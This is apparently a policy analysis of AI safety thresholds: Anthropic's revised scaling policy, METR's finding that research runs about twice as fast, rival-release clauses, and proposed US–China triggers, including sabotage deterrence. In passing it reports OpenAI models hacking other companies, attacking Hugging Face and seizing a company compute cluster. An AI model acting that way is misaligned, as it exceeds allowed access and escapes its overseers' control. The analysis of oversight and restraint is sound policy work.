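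On February 24, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy. The table compares its main promises before and after.

| Issue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | An implied pause in training and release | No implied pause; the company explains in a risk report why it is going ahead |
| AI automates AI research | An affirmative case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Work on public safety goals, once a model can fit two years of AI progress into one |
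| Theft by powerful governments | A commitment to stronger security at higher danger levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Start with strong safeguards and perhaps lower them | Start with weaker ones and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic clearly leads |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

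Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

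One board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer had set out the if-then framework, led the rewrite of the policy. He argued that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security.

Two researchers writing for GovAI disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and that it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and later argue that the extra risk was small. They still worried that a pause would have alerted governments in a way that no risk report could, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

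### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the company threshold closest to the promise to slow down once AI does most AI research. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworded it three times in 2026. One of the two ways to meet the July version, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

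The second is "dramatic acceleration". For this threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, so that progress seems likely to speed up further. The July revision clarified that the threshold excludes cases in which AI greatly helps research but other factors keep overall progress steady or slowing. The company acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

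Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and three times as much efficiency in using it, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

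Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much extra research labor this implies. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labor alone has diminishing returns. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, making efficiency improve three times as fast takes about nine times (3²) as much labor. Good ideas also get harder to find, so her estimate is roughly tenfold now, though very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold.

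By a simple calculation, a tenfold increase means AI contributes about nine-tenths of the effective research labor. A US trigger set at "most AI research" might therefore have fired well before Anthropic's did. In August 2026, Anthropic's models already wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), but Anthropic didn't think its research was moving twice as fast.

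### How Anthropic came to declare it

The public version of the August risk report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

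In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15. But it thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. If so, the public report may have understated the acceleration.

METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's acceleration the same day. Over 11 weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models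 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

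These figures don't show whether progress has doubled, because the confidence interval includes values on both sides of 2. The answer therefore depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic could reasonably say that it hadn't been able to show a doubling, but it could not have ruled one out, as its 2024 rules for thresholds would have required. The word "expect" also allowed a decision based on a forecast, since a company can expect a doubling before it can measure one.

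In early November Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. In its November 9 report on its new Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

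Anthropic may have been more candid in the prospectus because American law makes companies liable for misleading investors. Playing down an important fact there was riskier than doing so in its own risk report. A government would face no comparable penalty for failing to declare that it had crossed a threshold.

### What the declaration led to

The policy called for several measures once Anthropic crossed the threshold:

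- ambitious research projects on security
- central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious activity
- more systematic tests of how its models behave
- better internal testing of its safeguards
- public risk reports with outside review

Anthropic's finding didn't require a pause, and it may not have triggered even the strict requirement for outside review. The company must get such a review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but it had based its finding on future models and had just concluded that its newest released model did not cross it.

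One clause could still have required a delay. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that AI was starting to build its successors across the industry, which would make such evidence hard to find.

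In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month as the finding, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and described Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start. But the company was counting on AI to speed up its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read its October prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that the business would lose to rivals if the plan failed. He also concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Reaching the threshold was therefore both a safety warning and a sign that the business plan was working. Racing would also look most rewarding to a US government at that point.

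### When a rival goes first

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what others do. Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is looser, presenting its safeguards partly as recommendations for the industry. Whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

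OpenAI's framework also sets a much higher threshold than Anthropic's for the speed of AI research. Its most severe level applies if AI produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A developer moving twice as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. If OpenAI reached this level, it would have to halt further development until it had defined adequate safeguards, which is a tougher response than Anthropic's.

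A rival-release clause makes a company more willing to promise strong safeguards, because it can weaken them if its competitors don't match them. The clause can also deter cheating, since a developer that skips safeguards to get ahead loses some of its advantage if everyone else may then do the same. The 1936 naval treaty similarly let its members build bigger ships in response to Japan. But each company also gains from being the second to weaken its safeguards, because it can blame the first. A company that finds its safeguards expensive has more reason to judge its rivals' safeguards inadequate than to press for better ones.

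The starting point matters even more when companies know little about each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has five close rivals. Each has a 90 percent chance of having strong safeguards, and the company has a 50 percent chance of establishing whether it does, with all chances independent. Under a rule like Anthropic's old one, the company starts with strong safeguards and lowers them only if it can show that at least one rival lacks them. The chance of showing this for a given rival is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, so the chance that the company keeps strong safeguards is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent.

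Under a rule like the new one, the company starts with weaker safeguards and raises them only if it can show that all five rivals are safe. The probability of that is (0.9 × 0.5)⁵, or about 2 percent. The rivals behave the same way under both rules. Anthropic's separate promise for when it clearly leads would raise the 2 percent figure. Still, the example suggests that if Washington and Beijing each agreed to hold back only after confirming that the other was doing so, neither might ever start without good inspections.

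### The pauses of summer 2026

After the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, companies paused some training, then largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards.

These pauses may have depended more on judgment than on any rule written in advance. Anthropic's policy names no type of incident that requires a pause, though the company promises to "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the policy doesn't cover. The pauses show that companies will give up some speed to fix a specific fault, and fixing it gave them a reason to start again. If a company slowed down because research was getting faster, it isn't clear what it would need to fix before speeding up again.

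In its public statements, Anthropic also relied on judgment before it said it had met its threshold. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He called for a slower pace and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Two months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold.

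### Did the thresholds matter?

Anthropic's critics can point to a pattern in how the company changed its own rules. It narrowed a security standard eight days before applying it. It also replaced its threshold for automated research when its tests could barely rule out that a model had reached it, and the new threshold was higher and required less of the company. Each change had a plausible reason, but a company trying to avoid its commitments would have made much the same changes.

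Anthropic did activate costly safeguards for Opus 4 before it had to, though, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to escape its commitments. It says the old policy forced different teams to finish difficult safety work, and the safeguards it built then are still in place. Some later revisions also added checks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside review of a risk report, although the trust had not used that power for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

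The thresholds also gave outsiders something to check. Amodei could have warned about faster progress without a threshold, but METR could object to the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had set a factor of two as its threshold. The company then publicly admitted that it had met the threshold, less than nine months after dropping the implied pause. This is consistent with the idea that people are more willing to declare a threshold crossed when little follows from it, but it doesn't prove it, because the evidence of acceleration had also grown much stronger by November.

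The thresholds led Anthropic to prepare, measure and disclose, but never to stop building a more capable model. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause before the policy required a pause, so nobody knows whether it would have kept that promise.

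## Triggers proposed for US–China AI strategy

Anthropic had a threshold, but the American and Chinese governments have published none that applies to both of them. Their leaders met in May, September and November 2026. By December the two governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the American account, to keep people involved in major military action. They had not said what either would do if AI became more dangerous.

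### What the governments have agreed

The May summit led to plans for talks between officials. In July a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said Beijing was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the leaders had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). He didn't explain what the consensus required.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced a more definite agreement. In almost identical statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. But the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". A trigger using the American term could therefore apply to every chatbot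 or, if the term kept its usual meaning, to no existing system. In November Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The incident channel comes closest to a trigger, since a serious incident is supposed to lead to a warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said either side should be able to send a warning promptly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

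The US government may not know that it has an incident to report. According to IFP, neither California's AI law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had hacked other companies in July. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced that month, would give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents. A channel also fails if the other side doesn't answer, as when China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

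At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The limit is permanent, so it needs no indicator to trigger it, but somebody would still have to check compliance. An outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just approved what the machine proposed. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

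The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, is a purely American arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

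| Agreement | What the parties accept | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| September statements | Talks, and a channel for incidents | An "incident", which they don't define | A message to the other side |
| November understanding | A person takes part in major military decisions | None, because the limit always applies | None announced |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None reported | None reported |

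None of this commits either country to changing its AI strategy. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as including exchanges on testing and incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development".

### Why neither side will go further yet

Bessent's reason for ruling out a pause in September, that "the Chinese won't pause", is, taken literally, an objection only to pausing alone. An official with no other objection could safely promise to pause as soon as inspectors confirmed that China had paused, because the promise would never take effect if China didn't. The Center for American Progress says the remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation or that it might not.

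Other statements support the second reading. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead would see a Chinese pause as a chance to extend its lead.

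China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set out China's conditions in a post around the beginning of September. CCTV demanded a distinction between "what constitutes a genuine security threat and what is merely technological competition", and proof from the United States that any rules would work equally well against American companies. The post isn't a formal government position, but the Center for American Progress notes that many people took it as a signal of what Beijing wanted from the talks.

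The first demand is reasonable, since Beijing sees American chip controls as an attempt to hold back its industry. But it would be difficult to apply to the running example, AI that does most AI research, which may be dangerous and is also about the largest competitive advantage a country could have. If China made such a breakthrough, Washington could sincerely call it a security threat, and Beijing could sincerely see that complaint as an attempt to stop it from catching up.

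The think tank considers the second demand mostly met, partly because American states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits. That seems generous, because the audits don't begin until January 2028, the federal rules for reviewing models were still secret in mid-October, and the accord that Trump signed with the companies has no legal force.

### The proposals side by side

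Researchers and company leaders have proposed much more than the governments have accepted. Most of their proposals call for restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the main exception, relies on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The table breaks each proposal into the parts of a trigger.

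| Proposal | Indicator | Response | Observer | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's conditional pacing | Risk thresholds for automated AI research, still to be set | Officials consider moving staff and computing power to safer uses | A Commerce Department office, plus intelligence agencies for China | Nothing |
| Center for American Progress | A "genuine security threat" that both countries define | Steps to pace development | Not settled | Nothing, though the presidents would issue a joint statement |
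| Amodei's three steps | The speed at which AI improves AI | Limits on that speed, first among democracies and then worldwide | Evaluators working inside the companies | Company promises, then government rules |
| Goldstein and Salib | Whether China accepts a mutual slowdown | The United States throttles Chinese AI if it refuses | The US government | China's belief in the threat |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Training compute and numbers of chips | A ban from the first day | International inspectors | A treaty |
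| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A bid for dominance through AI | Sabotage, up to strikes on data centers | Each country's spies | Each country's fear of the other |

### Agreeing on a threshold without agreeing on the future

IFP makes the most interesting case for a trigger, arguing that a concrete threshold might let people with different forecasts compromise. The mild response it proposes helps, since progress could still be much faster than it is today.

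This works better when the two camps expect the chosen indicator to behave differently. Many skeptics accept that AI will soon do most AI research but doubt that this will speed up progress much, because a shortage of computing power or good ideas will hold it back. IFP also takes that possibility seriously. Suppose a skeptic sees a 90 percent chance that AI comes to do most of the research but only a 10 percent chance that progress doubles as a result, and she counts a slowdown as a loss of 10 units. Her expected loss is 9 units with a trigger based on AI's share of research, but only 1 unit with a trigger based on a doubling of progress.

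A worried colleague puts the chance of a doubling at 80 percent and thinks a slowdown would be worth 15 units in that case, so the second trigger is worth 12 units to him. He could offer the skeptic something worth more than 1 unit, such as faster permits for data centers, and both would gain. The American promise to slow down "once AI does most AI research" uses the wrong indicator for this bargain.

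The bargain also gets harder to strike as evidence comes in. A skeptic who accepts METR's November estimate for Anthropic can no longer treat a doubling as a remote possibility, so the skeptic's expected loss from making the promise rises from 1 unit toward 10. The promise was easy to make because the two forecasts were far apart, and the evidence brings them closer together. A threshold well above the current pace might restore some of that gap, but it would give less protection.

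Officials who agree on forecasts may still disagree about strategy. For example, two officials may both expect progress to double next year, but one may conclude that the United States should slow down and the other that this is exactly when it has to win.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi has insisted that the technology develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). If Trump is confident that the danger won't come, he should have little to lose by promising to slow down if it does, yet he hasn't made that promise. Perhaps he expects officials or rivals to claim that the threshold has been crossed when it hasn't. The risk of such false alarms is another reason to choose a clear indicator.

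Different forecasts can help governments reach an agreement, but they can also prevent one. Suppose Washington and Beijing each expect to be ahead when AI reaches the threshold. Each then expects to lose its lead in the slowdown, so neither signs, even though at least one of them must be wrong. Governments can agree on a trigger more easily when they disagree about whether something will happen than when they disagree about who will benefit.

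### Four routes to restraint

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes starting with a narrow definition of a security threat and widening it later. It also suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and take their questions. It argues that this doesn't require trust, because an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten Communist Party rule. Beijing probably fears a rushed American model more than its own companies' models.

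The governments have since taken up one of the think tank's suggestions, the incident channel, but have not published a definition. An obvious narrow definition is a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks outside computers, which both governments would presumably call a threat. If they had adopted that definition in June, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would have set off the trigger in July, and the United States would have had to act first. That might appeal to Beijing, and it explains why an American negotiator might prefer to leave the term undefined.

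Amodei thinks the conditions for slowing down have already been met, citing the acceleration since the summer and the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, but that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

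Participation in his plan remains conditional. Anthropic committed only to the first step, admitting outside evaluators. The second step needs government help, because some agreements between companies to limit progress would be legally difficult. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, would go only as far as verification allows. In November he also proposed legislation, including a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He gave his warning in September 2026, so the 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027. A treaty with China would have to be agreed remarkably quickly to matter by then.

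Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who expect China to refuse permanent second place, want the United States to have something to bargain with. They propose, in the words of their title, to "trade throttling for pacing." The United States would be ready to hold back Chinese AI, most obviously through chip controls, but would give up that option in return for a mutual slowdown.

The United States may have considerable unused leverage. IFP estimates that America and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the United States has only about ten times as much available. China narrows the gap through approved sales, smuggling, foreign chipmakers and rented cloud computing. Tighter controls could increase the American advantage to more than a hundredfold.

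But IFP wants those controls anyway, to extend the American lead. If the controls apply whether or not China slows down, China gains nothing from agreeing. Washington can bargain with them only if it is willing to lift them. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Washington may also be losing some of its leverage. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, although he thought it was probably many years behind.

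The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The ban would apply without waiting for any warning sign, so parties could not argue that a danger threshold hadn't yet been crossed. They would instead argue about when to lift the ban. It is meant to last until developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risk, but no numerical threshold marks that point. A country that thought it was falling behind would therefore have a strong reason to conclude that the point had been reached.

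The ban would also stop work that companies already do routinely, which makes it a much larger concession than a promise about the future. The agreement's designers acknowledged that the political will for it didn't exist.

### A trigger for sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that no great power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating it. The threatened country would first spy on the project, then secretly disrupt it, and if that failed, it might openly attack the computers or bomb the data centers. Since each country knows that the other could do this, neither should try for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain to each other how they would escalate and to build data centers far from cities.

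This trigger for escalation works only if both countries know what would set it off. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a bid for AI dominance can look like ordinary business, because companies also buy chips, train models and use AI in research. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a dangerous project or misread a harmless one.

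Even with good intelligence, a government that sabotaged suspected bids for AI dominance would often hit ordinary projects. If one large AI project in twenty were a real bid for dominance, and spies flagged 80 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the ordinary projects, then out of 1,000 projects they would flag 40 real bids and 95 ordinary ones. About seven in ten acts of sabotage would then hit an ordinary project. The government could wait for stronger evidence, but it might then be too late to stop a project that was about to pull decisively ahead.

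Defining the line is just as hard. "Dominance" describes an intention, and Washington and Beijing would judge the same project differently. Bessent says that American companies must keep their technological lead for the sake of defense, which a Chinese planner could easily take as an admission that the United States seeks dominance. A more concrete line would be AI that improves itself with little human help. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on that year's draft agreement, warned that once such a process is under way, it may move too fast for sabotage to stop it. An earlier line would include ordinary commercial research.

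If, as in the running example, Beijing's line were the point at which AI does most AI research, at least one American company had probably crossed it by November 2026, and China is not publicly known to have attacked in response. Beijing may have set its line elsewhere, not believed the evidence, acted secretly, or never meant to act. A line can't deter Washington if Washington can't tell these possibilities apart.

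RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation against a country that attacks. In the AI case, a government would have to strike first, in peacetime, at a rival that had only trained a model, and risk conventional or nuclear retaliation. The damage might also be temporary if the developer had copies of the model elsewhere.

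Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). In its favor, deterrence has worked without precise thresholds before, since NATO never specified exactly which Soviet advance would bring a nuclear response. Large AI projects are also hard to hide because they employ thousands of people and use enormous amounts of power. And the possibility of an attack can deter a government even if the attack isn't certain.

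The NATO comparison is less useful than it seems because NATO was vague about its response, but everyone could recognize an army crossing a border. With AI, the triggering event is uncertain too. Recent accidents show how hard it could be to identify. In July, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models took over one of the company's own computing clusters. When tensions are high, a government could mistake such a malfunction for foreign sabotage, or dismiss real sabotage as a malfunction.

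### Racing harder when the gap closes

Some triggers would end restraint. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already let their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do, and countries could do the same. Under such a trigger, the United States would race harder or loosen its safeguards if its lead over China shrank to a few months.

So far the US government has made such choices case by case. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model. White House officials accused Chinese developers of copying American models by training on their outputs, and the administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. It held back after American technology companies objected, according to the Center for American Progress. A fixed trigger would have required the administration to act despite opposition from much of the American industry.

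Loosening safeguards would also gain little time. If safeguards slowed a developer by a tenth (an invented figure), dropping them would gain about five weeks a year. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from copying American models could add about seven months to the lead. A government alarmed by a shrinking gap would therefore do better to prevent copying than to loosen safeguards.

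An escalation trigger could also conflict with a restraint trigger. If Washington promised to slow down once AI did most AI research, and to race if its lead fell below four months, both conditions could hold at once. Automated research makes this more likely, because a rival could catch up suddenly by stealing or copying a model. The president would then have to choose between the rules, using the discretion they were supposed to remove. A government that adopts both has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

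### Keeping a free hand

The case for refusing all these triggers is stronger in the US–China rivalry than in general. Beijing would value an American promise to slow down, so a negotiator would rather trade it for a concession than offer it freely. The two governments have only just begun to talk, and they don't yet share a term for what they are discussing. A threshold written now would also reflect what people feared in 2026. Even IFP only wants Washington and Beijing to draft compatible guidelines and work out which verification methods they might use. American and Chinese companies set a modest precedent for this in 2024, when they signed safety commitments in Seoul.

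China is also leaving itself free to decide case by case. Its September statement promises talks and a channel, and Beijing would decide whether the United States has met CCTV's conditions.

People who disagree about triggers may be disagreeing about one of three different things, which a simple model with invented numbers can separate. If automated research is dangerous and both countries slow down, the United States gains 10 units. If the research is safe and both slow down, it loses 1. If it slows down and China doesn't, it loses 4 whether or not the research is dangerous. Under a trigger, the United States always slows down. Under case-by-case judgment, it slows down only if the research is dangerous and China will match it, and even then political pressure sometimes prevents it.

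| Who is judging | Chance of danger | Chance that China matches | Chance that a free government acts when it should | Value of the trigger | Value of a free hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the trigger | 30% | 90% | 30% | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| Doubts the danger | 10% | 90% | 30% | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| Doubts China | 30% | 60% | 30% | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Trusts the US government | 30% | 90% | 90% | 1.67 | 2.43 |

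Each of the three opponents accepts two of the supporter's three estimates but still rejects the trigger. They could argue for a long time without noticing that their objections differ.

IFP's idea of agreeing on a threshold is meant for opponents who doubt the danger. They would give up much less under a trigger that fired only on clear evidence of danger than under one that fired regardless of the evidence.

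Bessent's stated objection is that of the opponent who doubts China. The best change for that opponent is to have the American slowdown start only after inspectors confirm a Chinese one. This removes the loss of 4 units and raises the trigger's value to 1.38, compared with 0.54 for case-by-case judgment. The calculation assumes that the inspectors are right, so this opponent should care more about inspections than about where the threshold is.

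Neither change would persuade someone who trusts the government to act when it should. That person would need evidence that a future president would delay a justified slowdown, and that evidence comes from the government's past conduct rather than from more data on AI or China.

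## Designs that combine a trigger with judgment

Those estimates compared a slowdown that always happens with a president who is free to do nothing. A law can also settle part of the response in advance and leave the rest to whoever is in office. Five designs do this, each meant to prevent a different failure.

A mandatory review requires leaders to decide by a deadline once an indicator crosses its threshold. With a 60-day limit, the Obama administration would have had to say whether the 2013 overthrow of Egypt's government was a coup. It could still have decided on the last day to continue aid to Egypt, because a deadline doesn't make leaders more willing to act.

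Under an act-or-explain rule, the response takes effect unless leaders publicly override it and give reasons. A president can't avoid a slowdown by asking for another three months of data, because the slowdown begins while the data come in. But leaders can fall into repeating stock reasons, as presidents did in the yearly letters certifying Pakistan.

Small staged responses make it less painful to admit that AI has reached a threshold, but they are slow. If three stages start six months apart and the indicator doubles every four months, it will be eight times as high when the last stage starts as when the first did.

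If an independent body decides whether the trigger has been met, the decision doesn't rest with the people who would suffer the consequences. This doesn't help if the body can't see the evidence or if officials can ignore its finding.

Thresholds can also expire unless lawmakers renew them, which prevents an outdated number from staying in force. But then opponents can end the limit just by blocking its renewal. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the number expire while keeping the duty to measure and review.

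### Weapons that cost too much

The United States has long applied an act-or-explain rule to its weapons programs. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Pentagon must notify Congress if a major program's cost per unit rises at least 15 percent above its current baseline. A rise of 25 percent is a "critical" breach. Since 2009, a program with a critical breach has had to end unless the defense secretary certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, and that it matters more than whatever the Pentagon will cut to pay for it. The secretary must also certify that the new cost estimate is reasonable and that management can control costs.

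The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* counted 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. POGO, a watchdog group, reports that the law ended only four of the programs involved. The F-35 fighter continued even though its cost nearly doubled. The Pentagon later certified the Sentinel nuclear missile to continue after its cost had risen 81 percent.

When the Pentagon certifies a program, it must still restructure the program and withdraw its most recent major approval, which the program then has to earn again. It did both with Sentinel in July 2024. But restructuring often fails to control costs. In 2011 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that 18 of the 47 programs with breaches had breached more than once.

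Some breaches are close to false alarms, so ending only a few programs isn't necessarily a failure. An upgrade to the AWACS radar plane breached the lower threshold mainly because the order fell from 31 aircraft to 24, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Spreading fixed costs over 24 planes instead of 31 can raise the cost of each by up to 29 percent, even if nothing goes wrong. A law that made cancellation automatic would end such programs along with the real failures. The existing law may also have deterred some overruns, which wouldn't appear in these counts.

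Other breaches come too late for cancellation to save much money. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* found that more than half of the breaches identified from 2012 to 2021 came after production had begun. By then the Pentagon has already paid for most of the development. An AI trigger that fires after companies have built their data centers would have the same problem.

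The Pentagon could once avoid a breach by adopting a higher cost estimate as the new baseline. In 2006 Congress added a second test against the original estimate, with limits on cost growth of 30 and 50 percent. An AI trigger would also need a fixed baseline. Suppose the trigger fired only when progress was twice as fast as the year before. If progress became 1.5 times as fast each year, the trigger would never fire, even though progress after three years would be more than three times as fast as at the start.

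### Who could declare that AI has crossed the line

The defense secretary decides whether to continue a weapons program that has gone over budget, but usually wants the weapon. An AI law could give the equivalent decision to someone with less at stake.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious government candidate. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. The money would pay for expertise, but the center still wouldn't be independent, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire. Intelligence agencies would be better at judging Chinese progress, but they too answer to the president, who could keep an unwelcome finding secret.

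A joint US–China panel would be harder for either president to control. But either government could block a finding if both had to agree, and if only one government's approval were needed, the country that was behind in AI could declare a danger to slow its rival. The panel would be more useful for confirming facts, such as how many chips a site contains, than for deciding when to slow down.

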